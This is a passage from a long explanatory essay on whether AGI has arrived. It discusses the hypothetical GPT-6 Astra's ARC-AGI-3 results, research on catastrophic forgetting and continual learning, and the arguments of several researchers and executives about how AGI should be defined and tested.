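People finished 42% of the public games, however. At that rate, each game completed by a person would cost about $35, so Astra was roughly ten times as expensive. The real gap is probably smaller, because people presumably fail the harder private games more often.

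The foundation also compares costs based on energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the electricity for one attempt would cost about 0.067 cents. The foundation considers this a closer comparison with AI than the fee. But Astra's price covers chips, buildings and OpenAI's profit as well as electricity, so comparing it with the cost of a brain's energy makes Astra look more wasteful than it is.

### How much a high score proves

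There is a good case that Astra learned the games. They were private and had no instructions, and the designers had made them unlike the public ones. Astra needed fewer moves than most people who finished them, so it had to work out the rules as it played, and its notes show it doing so. Several companies' models now score above 95%, so the result is also unlikely to be an accident of one run.

The main doubt is whether a system was trained on similar games before the test. The public games have been available since March, and the foundation showed three early ones in July 2025. A developer could have modeled thousands of practice games on them. The foundation aims to exclude systems prepared specially for its test, but outsiders can't inspect everything that went into a model's training. By Chollet's formula, a score achieved after such practice would be evidence of less intelligence than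 the same score without it.

The learning is real despite this doubt. Someone who has played hundreds of video games still has to learn the next one, and many of the human testers had presumably played some too. But the doubt leaves open how far the ability extends. Astra and Claude Opus 5 both scored 67 on an index of coding ability in tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis, cited by TNW. Astra had scored about twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness, so being much better at learning these games did not make it better at writing software. Chollet might reply that coding tests mostly reward skills a model already has. Even so, anyone who takes the games as a measure of general learning ability needs to show that this ability helps with other tasks.

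A new kind of test would provide better evidence, especially in the first weeks, before developers have had time to practise for it. But early scores can also mislead. Models did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first partly because the harness kept erasing their reasoning.

ARC Prize says it does not call Astra an AGI because the games are limited. They have a narrow format, definite goals and deterministic rules. Because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, a player can test a theory with a single move. By contrast, a saleswoman who loses a client after changing her pitch may need months to find out whether the pitch was to blame. The games also have an answer, while a scientist has to decide which problems are worth solving. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

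The foundation's view that passing its test doesn't prove AGI is consistent with its position in April, though one could accuse it of changing its standard. In April, when the models were failing, it called its human data the "receipt" for its claim that AGI had not arrived. Under the foundation's definition, passing such a test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. The foundation also says it made clear at the launch that full marks would not prove AGI.

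The games are also short. People who finished one typically needed about eight minutes, whereas most jobs take months to learn. When GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score in November, users complained that on long tasks it stopped to ask strange questions and repeated the same steps, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). These second-hand anecdotes don't show how common the problems are, but ARC-AGI-3 would not have revealed such faults if they appear only after hours of work.

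## Learning new tasks without losing old ones

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can learn each game, but not that it could still play the first one after learning the fiftieth. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to acquire skills efficiently but doesn't mention keeping them. Neural networks can forget old skills when they learn new ones, whereas someone who learns to drive doesn't usually forget how to cook.

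In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue that an AGI has to learn and remember many tasks, including tasks that may not come up again for a long time. Researchers call this continual learning. Sutskever's eager 15-year-old would need it too, because a trainee couldn't become a doctor if learning each new lesson meant forgetting the previous one.

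A language model with fixed weights keeps all its old skills but doesn't retain what it learns from its context, so it meets half of the requirement. It can lose old skills when a developer trains it on something new.

### Why a network forgets

McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (1989). *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their best-known experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15.

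People forget much more gradually. In an older experiment that French describes, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned a different adjective for each syllable. The new pairs interfered with the old ones, which the volunteers forgot bit by bit.

A network forgets because its tasks share weights. For example, suppose a toy network adds up the weights of whichever inputs are switched on. Task A switches on inputs 1 and 2, and the correct output is 2. Training has set the three weights to 1, 1 and 0, so the network gets task A right. Task B switches on inputs 1 and 3, and the correct output is 3. The network outputs 1, so training raises the first and third weights equally until they add up to 3. The weights are now 2, 1 and 1. The output for task B is now correct, but the output for task A has risen from 2 to 3, and nothing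 in task B's training data corrects the mistake.

The toy network could have handled both tasks, since weights of 1, 1 and 2 would answer both correctly. If we had alternated between the tasks during training, it would have learned weights that suit both. Developers train language models on a mixture of material partly for this reason. But that works only if they have all the material at the start, and a worker keeps meeting new problems that weren't available then.

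Giving every task its own weights would prevent the interference, but French points out that shared weights are also what allow a network to generalize. If a network had separate weights for each sum, learning one sum would never interfere with another, but it couldn't help with another either.

Animals can also forget in this way. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a signal, and then 8 seconds after it. When the delay went back to 40 seconds, they took as long to adjust as they had the first time. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people learning new movements also showed signs of catastrophic interference, under some conditions but not others.

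Perfect retention would be too strict a criterion for an AGI. Most people who passed a calculus exam 12 years ago would fail it today, but they could presumably relearn the subject faster than a beginner. A fairer requirement is that old skills fade slowly and come back quickly with practice. Some networks relearn lost material quickly, although French notes that much of what they forget is lost too thoroughly for that.

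### Forward and backward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced measures that are useful for checking both halves of the requirement. The tester trains a system on $T$ tasks in order and, after each one, tests it on all of them. $R_{i,j}$ is its accuracy on task $j$ after it has finished training on task $i$, and $\bar{b}_i$ is the accuracy of an untrained network on task $i$. Then:

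$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left( R_{T,i} - R_{i,i} \right)$$

$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=2}^{T} \left( R_{i-1,i} - \bar{b}_i \right)$$

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the system finished learning them and the end. Catastrophic forgetting is a large negative value. Forward transfer measures how much earlier tasks help with a later one before the system has trained on it. Here is an invented example with three tasks, in percent:

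| Tested after training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Task 1 | 90 | 25 | 12 |
| Task 2 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Task 3 | 60 | 80 | 88 |

The score on the first task falls from 90% to 60% and the score on the second from 85% to 80%, so backward transfer is (−30 − 5) ÷ 2, or −17.5 percentage points. Backward transfer excludes the third task because no task came after it. Forward transfer is (15 + 5) ÷ 2, or 10 points.

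Neither number means much without the final average accuracy, which is 76% here, because a system that never learned anything would have a backward transfer of zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found a milder case of this problem when they trained networks on 20 versions of a handwriting test, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Giving each version its own small network prevented forgetting completely, but the average accuracy after one pass through the data was only 56%.

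Their results also show how much the order of the training examples matters. An ordinary network trained on the 20 versions one after another ended with an average accuracy of 53% and a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes through each version, accuracy dropped to 43% and backward transfer to −40 points, because more training on each new version made the network forget more of the earlier ones. When it saw the same examples in shuffled order, the network reached 89% accuracy.

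Other researchers define forward transfer differently, so scores from two papers may not be comparable. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the system's accuracy after learning a task with that of a separate network trained only on that task, which shows whether earlier learning improved the final result. Neither definition shows whether the system learned faster, which is what Chollet cares about. To measure speed, a tester has to record accuracy repeatedly during each task and plot a learning curve, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest.

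### Four kinds of remedy

One remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training. *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) compares several versions on a network that learned to sort pictures a few kinds at a time. Without replay, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 96 points. Basic replay with 500 stored pictures reduced the loss to 45 points, and a version that also stored the network's earlier responses reduced it to 22. When the tester told the network which task each picture came from, basic replay lost less than 4 points. Much of the loss with basic replay therefore came from confusing one task with another, a serious weakness in a job where problems arrive without labels.

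Replay also requires storing examples from earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks, because each new task adds more examples to store. A company that adapts someone else's model usually doesn't have the original training data to replay.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed protecting the weights that matter most to old tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

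$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left( \theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i} \right)^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_B$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i$ is a weight, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value after training on the old task. $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

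In the toy network, task A doesn't use the third weight, so $F_3$ is zero and the weight can move freely. Training on task B then raises it to 2 and leaves the others at 1, and the network gets both tasks right. Equal penalties on all three weights would have left both answers wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real network, where equal penalties reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly.

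They tested their method on handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task, and then on sets of ten Atari games. A score of 10 meant playing all ten games at least as well as a person. The system learned several games with the penalty, but without it never learned to play more than one and scored below 1. The Atari system also replayed recent experience and had a few weights reserved for each game, so its results weren't due to the penalty alone.

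Later results are mixed. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work and confirmed that the method forgets much less than ordinary training but learns new tasks slightly less well. On Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated-digit test, it averaged only 55% accuracy after one pass through the training data. Their own method, which stores some old examples and alters any update that would increase the error on them, averaged 86%.

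Developers can also add new parts and leave the old ones alone. One popular method for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares it to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and points out that no reasonable number of sticky notes would turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. If each skill has its own set of extra weights, learning a new skill can't damage the others. But something has to choose the right set for each job, and a job may need two skills at once.

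The remaining option is to leave all the weights unchanged and have the harness save what the system learns as notes. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Saving notes can't cause catastrophic forgetting because the weights don't change, but the system can still lose information if it writes a poor summary or fails to find the right file.

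### Experiments on language models

Most early experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. A 2024 review, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, still concluded that deep neural networks almost completely lack the human ability to learn continually. Several groups have since tested whether language models can do better.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own training material. In their method, SEAL, they give the model a passage and ask it to list what follows from the passage. They fine-tune the model on its list, then ask it questions about the passage without showing it the text. They then train the model to write more lists like those that led to right answers.

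| What a 7-billion-weight model studied | Correct answers after one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own list, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own list, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on the original passage taught the model almost nothing it could use. Fine-tuning on a rewritten version helped a good deal, much as students often learn more from making notes than from rereading a textbook.

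SEAL did not solve forgetting, though. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model's weights on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. They had not included any protection against this, and the model did not collapse completely. SEAL is also slow to train, because testing each candidate list means fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, observes that a model could in principle rewrite its harness as well as its weights, but its experiments change only the weights.

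The training method greatly affects how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested older abilities, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and handling drawers for the robot.

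With reinforcement learning, the models improved at the new task and stayed almost as good at the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning could match that improvement only with a loss of old skills, and in mathematics that loss was sharp even for small gains.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the task's questions:

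$$D = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the original model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 30% of the time, and a wrong answer 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning might change these figures to 66%, 33% and 1%, for a divergence of about 0.14. If the examples in supervised fine-tuning always use the second answer, the figures might become 1%, 98% and 1%, for a divergence of about 2.3. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but supervised fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour far more than the task required.

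In a small digit-sorting network, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, it explained 71%. The researchers also worked out which example answers would change the small network's behaviour least, and supervised fine-tuning on those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the model's existing behaviour, and a careful choice of examples can have the same effect.

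This is one of the more encouraging results for continual learning, but it has limits. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one new task at a time, whereas a worker keeps getting new tasks for years, and they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones and a model that already succeeds occasionally, because it works by reinforcing successful attempts.

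*Nested Learning* (2025), from Google researchers, changes the design of the network itself. In their system, Hope, some parts update quickly to follow the immediate context, while others change slowly and hold more stable patterns. They report that this improves continual learning and the use of long contexts. They also describe forgetting as a natural result of squeezing information into a network of limited size. Limited space must eventually cause forgetting, but the toy network shows that forgetting can happen long before space runs out. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models there, thinks Hope's results don't solve the problem but suggest that updating at several speeds reduces interference.

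A few commercial products already learn from use in a limited sense. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns records of a model's work into training data. For example, it treats a customer-support agent's edit to the model's suggested reply as a correction, and a reopened ticket as a failure. The company's clients then retrain the model and test it before release. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature from MVTec Software that adapts its image-recognition software to changing factory conditions. Both products are for specialised models, and Datawizz's announcement gives no figures for how well its clients' models keep their old skills.

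Goodhart also gives a reason companies may not want a general model that learns from every user. People trust a model partly because it works the same way from day to day, and one that kept changing might treat each user differently. Transformer adds that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist.

### The case for learning on the job

Patel (2025) thinks the lack of continual learning is the main reason companies find it hard to get humanlike work from language models. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use them for podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten, which wouldn't have mattered much if they had improved. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and working out what he and his audience liked. A model could learn some of his taste during a session but lost it by the end.

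Dwarkesh Patel compares the use of notes to teaching the saxophone through written instructions alone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and tries to play without having practised, and so on. He argues that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* concludes that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, developers are wasting their effort by training them to use each piece of office software, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

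The saxophone comparison is somewhat unfair. A beginner lacks control of her lips and fingers, and words can't give her that. A language model that reads notes about a podcast can already write well, so it is more like a professional clarinettist who reads advice about the saxophone. Much office work also consists of following rules and preferences that people can write down, such as which clients want a phone call before an invoice.

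### The case for notes and retraining

The opposing view is that a system can get the benefits of learning on the job without changing its weights as it works. Patel himself makes this case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If an employee needs six months to become productive, a developer might fit six months of experience into the model's context.

A rough calculation suggests this is plausible for text. If a new employee reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, six months of work comes to about 2.5 million words. Transformer notes that an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could take in 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels. Video would need far more space, and a model that can hold a long record may not use all of it well.

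Regular retraining is another substitute. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* imagines developers fine-tuning a model weekly, and eventually daily, on data that includes its recent work. Ryan Greenblatt, also replying to Patel, argues that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. He thinks machines do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but he sees both as differences of degree. He also suspects that a little fine-tuning would have fixed Patel's transcripts, and that something other than learning limits models on many useful tasks.

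Others doubt that the gap will matter much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in *Transformer*, expects larger systems to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks current models would transform the world even without continual learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he finds many of Patel's reasons for expecting slow progress unconvincing.

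Patel replies that a context can't keep growing as a system serves more users, and that people don't learn by storing a complete record. They compress their experience, which helps them see what different cases have in common. He also thinks it wasteful that a model does millions of real assignments and learns nothing from them. That is a reason to make lasting changes to the weights, which a developer could do by retraining once a week on records of use. It doesn't show that a system must change its weights while it works.

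Patel and his critics are partly talking about different things. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, but Patel's strongest examples involve skills that people find hard to describe. Henry Molaison, who had amnesia, got better at tracing a star even though he could not remember practicing, whereas a model may be able to look up every practice session and still be no better at the task.

### Whether notes can replace practice

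The evidence so far is mixed. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that their model could fully understand when it had them in its context, but even after SEAL training it answered fewer than half the questions without them. For facts, keeping the text was clearly better than changing the weights. The reverse was true for grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. A small model solved none of them when it saw the examples only in its context, but after it chose variations of the examples and trained briefly on them, it succeeded in 72.5% of attempts.

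The puzzle result is weak evidence for practice because it comes from only eight puzzles, which the researchers chose from those this kind of training could solve. Much larger models now solve most such puzzles from context alone, so the advantage of changing the weights may shrink as models improve, at least for short tasks. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness kept its reasoning as well as its notes. The notes alone left out something important even within a single game, but the fuller record that made up for this was also stored outside the weights.

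A better experiment would follow one job for several months. Researchers could give several employers four versions of the same model: one with no memory, one that keeps notes, one with the full record in its context, and one whose weights the developer updates every night. New human employees would do the same work and get the same feedback. Every month, each version and each employee would handle fresh cases without help, and judges would rate the results without knowing who produced them.

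If the version with notes improved as much as the people did, and for as long, it would be hard to argue that an AGI must change its weights. Patel's view would gain support if that version levelled off after a few weeks while the people and the retrained version kept improving. The job should include some things that are easy to write down, such as tax rules, and some that aren't, such as an editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long.

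The researchers could then give the notes to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy immediately worked as well as the retrained version, the notes would contain everything useful that the retrained version had learned from practice. They could also give the same notes to a new hire. If she still needed months to catch up, that would show that people can't replace practice with notes in this job, and that a machine able to do so would have an advantage over them.

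Such a test should also end by repeating the first month's tasks. Nightly updates might make a system excellent at its current work while it slowly forgot how to do earlier tasks, and a system that relies on notes might accumulate so many that it missed an old instruction that still applied. Hendrycks and colleagues' memory score covers recall over hours or days, but an employer would want to know whether the system could still do the annual accounts after eleven months of other work.

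## Whether AGI has arrived, and whether there is a line to cross

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so nobody has yet had time to follow it through a year of work and check what it still remembers. Several prominent people declared that AGI had arrived anyway, and others had already said so about much weaker models. Some critics reply that present systems lack something essential, and others doubt that "Is this an AGI?" is a useful question.

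### The case that AGI is here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, an AI researcher at Stanford, made the claim in a 2023 magazine essay, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". As Musser recounts, they based it on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They define generality as breadth, meaning that a system can discuss almost any subject, attempt many kinds of task and follow instructions for a new one. They compared the models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although its successors are far faster and more reliable.

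Agüera y Arcas thinks language made this possible. A language model trains only to predict the next word, but doing that well takes so much knowledge of the world that he calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He accepts that language and reasoning can be separate in people, since someone who loses the ability to speak after a brain injury may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. He argues that they are not separate in a language model, and that the model can also use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

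This is a good argument that language models can attempt almost anything, but it isn't evidence of how well they do it, which Agüera y Arcas treats as a separate matter. His definition also implies that AGI arrived without most of the consequences people associate with it. For example, an employer who replaced her accountant with a language model in 2023 because she had heard that AGI existed would soon have found that the model did the job worse.

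The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, defended a more demanding version in the journal *Nature* in February 2026. They start from the common idea that a general intelligence can do almost all the mental tasks a human can do. No single person is an expert in every field, so they think it unfair to require that of a machine. They also don't require perfection, or a mind that works like ours.

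Part of their evidence is Turing's test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, and took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. (The researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 36%.)

Chen and colleagues are right that no individual could pass a test of expertise in everything. But a person who knows no organic chemistry can usually learn some and remember it next month, and GPT-5 scored zero when Hendrycks and colleagues tested its ability to store long-term memories. For GPT-5 to count as able to do "almost all" mental tasks, the phrase would have to exclude many tasks that take people weeks.

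Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in 1997, has apparently come to a similar view. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* mentions that the physicist who invented the term had recently said AGI was already here. But nobody had shown that the models available that spring met his original definition, which covered nearly all industrial and military work.

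### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman was more cautious about Astra than the headlines suggested. At the launch, according to Live Science, he said that people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level idea. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he had also agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

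Accounts differ on whether Jensen Huang had a definition in mind when he said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society found none in his remarks, while The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used OpenAI's description of systems "generally smarter than humans".

He had been more specific earlier in the year, when he said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing that AGI had arrived. He expected an AGI to remain uneven but to manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, R&D World reports. One possible test is OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. If OSWorld were a fair sample of computer work, that score would be impressive but well short of managing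 almost any task.

Jensen Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" without defining AGI. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he had used a definition and said that AGI already existed. His example was an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero. Making such an app is a strange test of general intelligence, because success depends so much on luck and fashion. Nearly everyone would fail it, while a narrow program that made thousands of apps might pass with one of them.

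Huang also had a commercial interest. The Next Web points out that NVIDIA invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained Astra. He could still be right, but his post contained nothing that readers could check.

### What the sceptics think is missing

Mike Knoop of ARC Prize wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports, which leaves open that Astra might qualify. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. That seems right, but if no test is enough, a sceptic can always ask for another one. Knoop would therefore have to say in advance what collection of results would change his mind.

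Joscha Bach, a researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the entire internet. He imagines one that is more compact than we are and has read far less, yet learns and reasons much better. Astra falls far short of this standard if we count its training, but so does every human being. The standard is attractive as a research goal, but making it a minimum for AGI would require a machine to outdo the people whose intelligence it is supposed to match.

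Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is hardly evidence that Astra isn't AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be a strong candidate. The lack of creativity is a better objection, but it is hard to test. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. If mathematicians accept the proof, it will be difficult to deny that a machine produced an original idea. But as the AGI Society points out, that machine was a more capable internal model, not Astra, which helped put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

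### Ten tasks from a bet

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had chosen for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters without making anything up
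- do the same with a new novel
- write lively short biographies with no invented facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
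- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on at least eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Astra has a good claim to the video game task, although the games in ARC-AGI-3 are simpler than most commercial games. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof counts towards the mathematics task, but that is one proof, and the task covers any proof a judge might pick. The biography and legal brief tasks look less certain. On a knowledge test by the research firm Artificial Analysis, Astra's rate of hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact, was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, TNW reports. That rate is a reason for doubt, although it doesn't measure how often Astra would invent a case if it could look up the law while writing.

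Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Three of the ten support this objection, because they require prize-winning work that most people never produce. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still need to write a great book, write a great screenplay or make a great discovery. Marcus also helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

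The objection is fair if Marcus means that a system can't be an AGI if it completes fewer than eight of the tasks. It is much weaker against the rule as he and Brundage framed it, because strong evidence of AGI needn't be the only possible evidence. The seven tasks that don't require prize-caliber work are probably more useful for judging present systems. Most adults can easily understand a film, so a machine that couldn't do so reliably would lack an ability nearly everyone has.

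### Tests that Astra has and hasn't taken

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's time, and concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's results come mostly from recent benchmarks. Besides the scores on ARC-AGI-3 and tests of office work, OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands to a computer. The society also lists 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with the help of tools. We can call the FrontierMath result a pass in the ordinary sense, and the ARC-AGI-3 result too if the harness keeps the model's reasoning. The others are harder to classify, because we can't call a score such as 57% a pass or a failure until someone decides what score an AGI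 should get.

For some older tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test in 2001. To pass, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. This requirement made sense for programs that people wrote line by line, but it fits neural networks badly. Developers often can't explain why a network produced a particular sentence, even a dull one, so a network might pass without being creative.

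Other proposed abilities remain untested in Astra. The best-known test that a language model can't take by itself is the coffee test, which requires a robot to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that people often attribute it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Nilsson's employment test includes manual jobs. The Robot Student Test, which requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree alongside people, would take years.

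Researchers have tested Astra mainly on tasks that are cheap to set up, fit on a screen and finish within hours or days. We know much less about how it performs on physical tasks or tasks that take months, which are also the ones sceptics expect it to fail. So neither its many good scores on short tests nor the absence of long tests can settle whether it is AGI.

### Adaptable instead of general

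Some researchers think AGI is the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general, so it makes no sense to build a general machine in its image. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever. Programs that easily beat him aren't hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They argue that we don't notice how specialised we are because we can't perceive the things we can't do.

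Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and answer that even if it is true, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

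Both sides are partly right, but their dispute depends on an unusually strict meaning of "general". A general store doesn't stock every product, and a general practitioner doesn't treat animals. When people call human intelligence general, they usually mean it covers a very wide range of the things people care about. Unlike the chess program, Carlsen can also drive, follow a joke and learn a new language.

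Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, since no machine with limited resources could do well in every computable environment. They call the definitions from Chollet and from Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, because both call human abilities general. They consider OpenAI's definition unmeasurable, because the list of tasks never stops growing. The objection about inconsistency is mostly about the label. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same words to define "human-level intelligence", this objection would no longer apply, and their tests would be the same.

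They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a replacement. This is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns. This resembles Chollet's definition, but without humans as the standard of comparison.

But speed could be measured in hours, examples or computation, and Goldfeder and colleagues would have to choose. A slow learner that runs as 1,000 copies might master a job sooner than a person, although Chollet would call it a far less efficient learner. Goldfeder and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave "useful" undefined. Testing whether a system can surpass people at "any task humans can do" requires a sample of tasks, which is the same difficulty they find in OpenAI's definition. Their standard is also higher than that of most definitions of AGI because it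 requires superhuman results.

Their argument for specialisation has more practical force. A system with limited resources that trains on many unrelated tasks can devote fewer of them to each, and learning one task can interfere with another. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else. They say the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. According to R&D World, Marcus also admires AlphaFold and suggests that AGI may not be the right goal for now.

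Specialists don't have to be separate products, though. Some language models already send each piece of text to the internal part best suited to it, and Goldfeder and colleagues take this as support for their view. But a person who uses such a model still gets one system that answers questions about tax, poetry and plumbing, however the developer divided it internally.

### Doubts about a finish line

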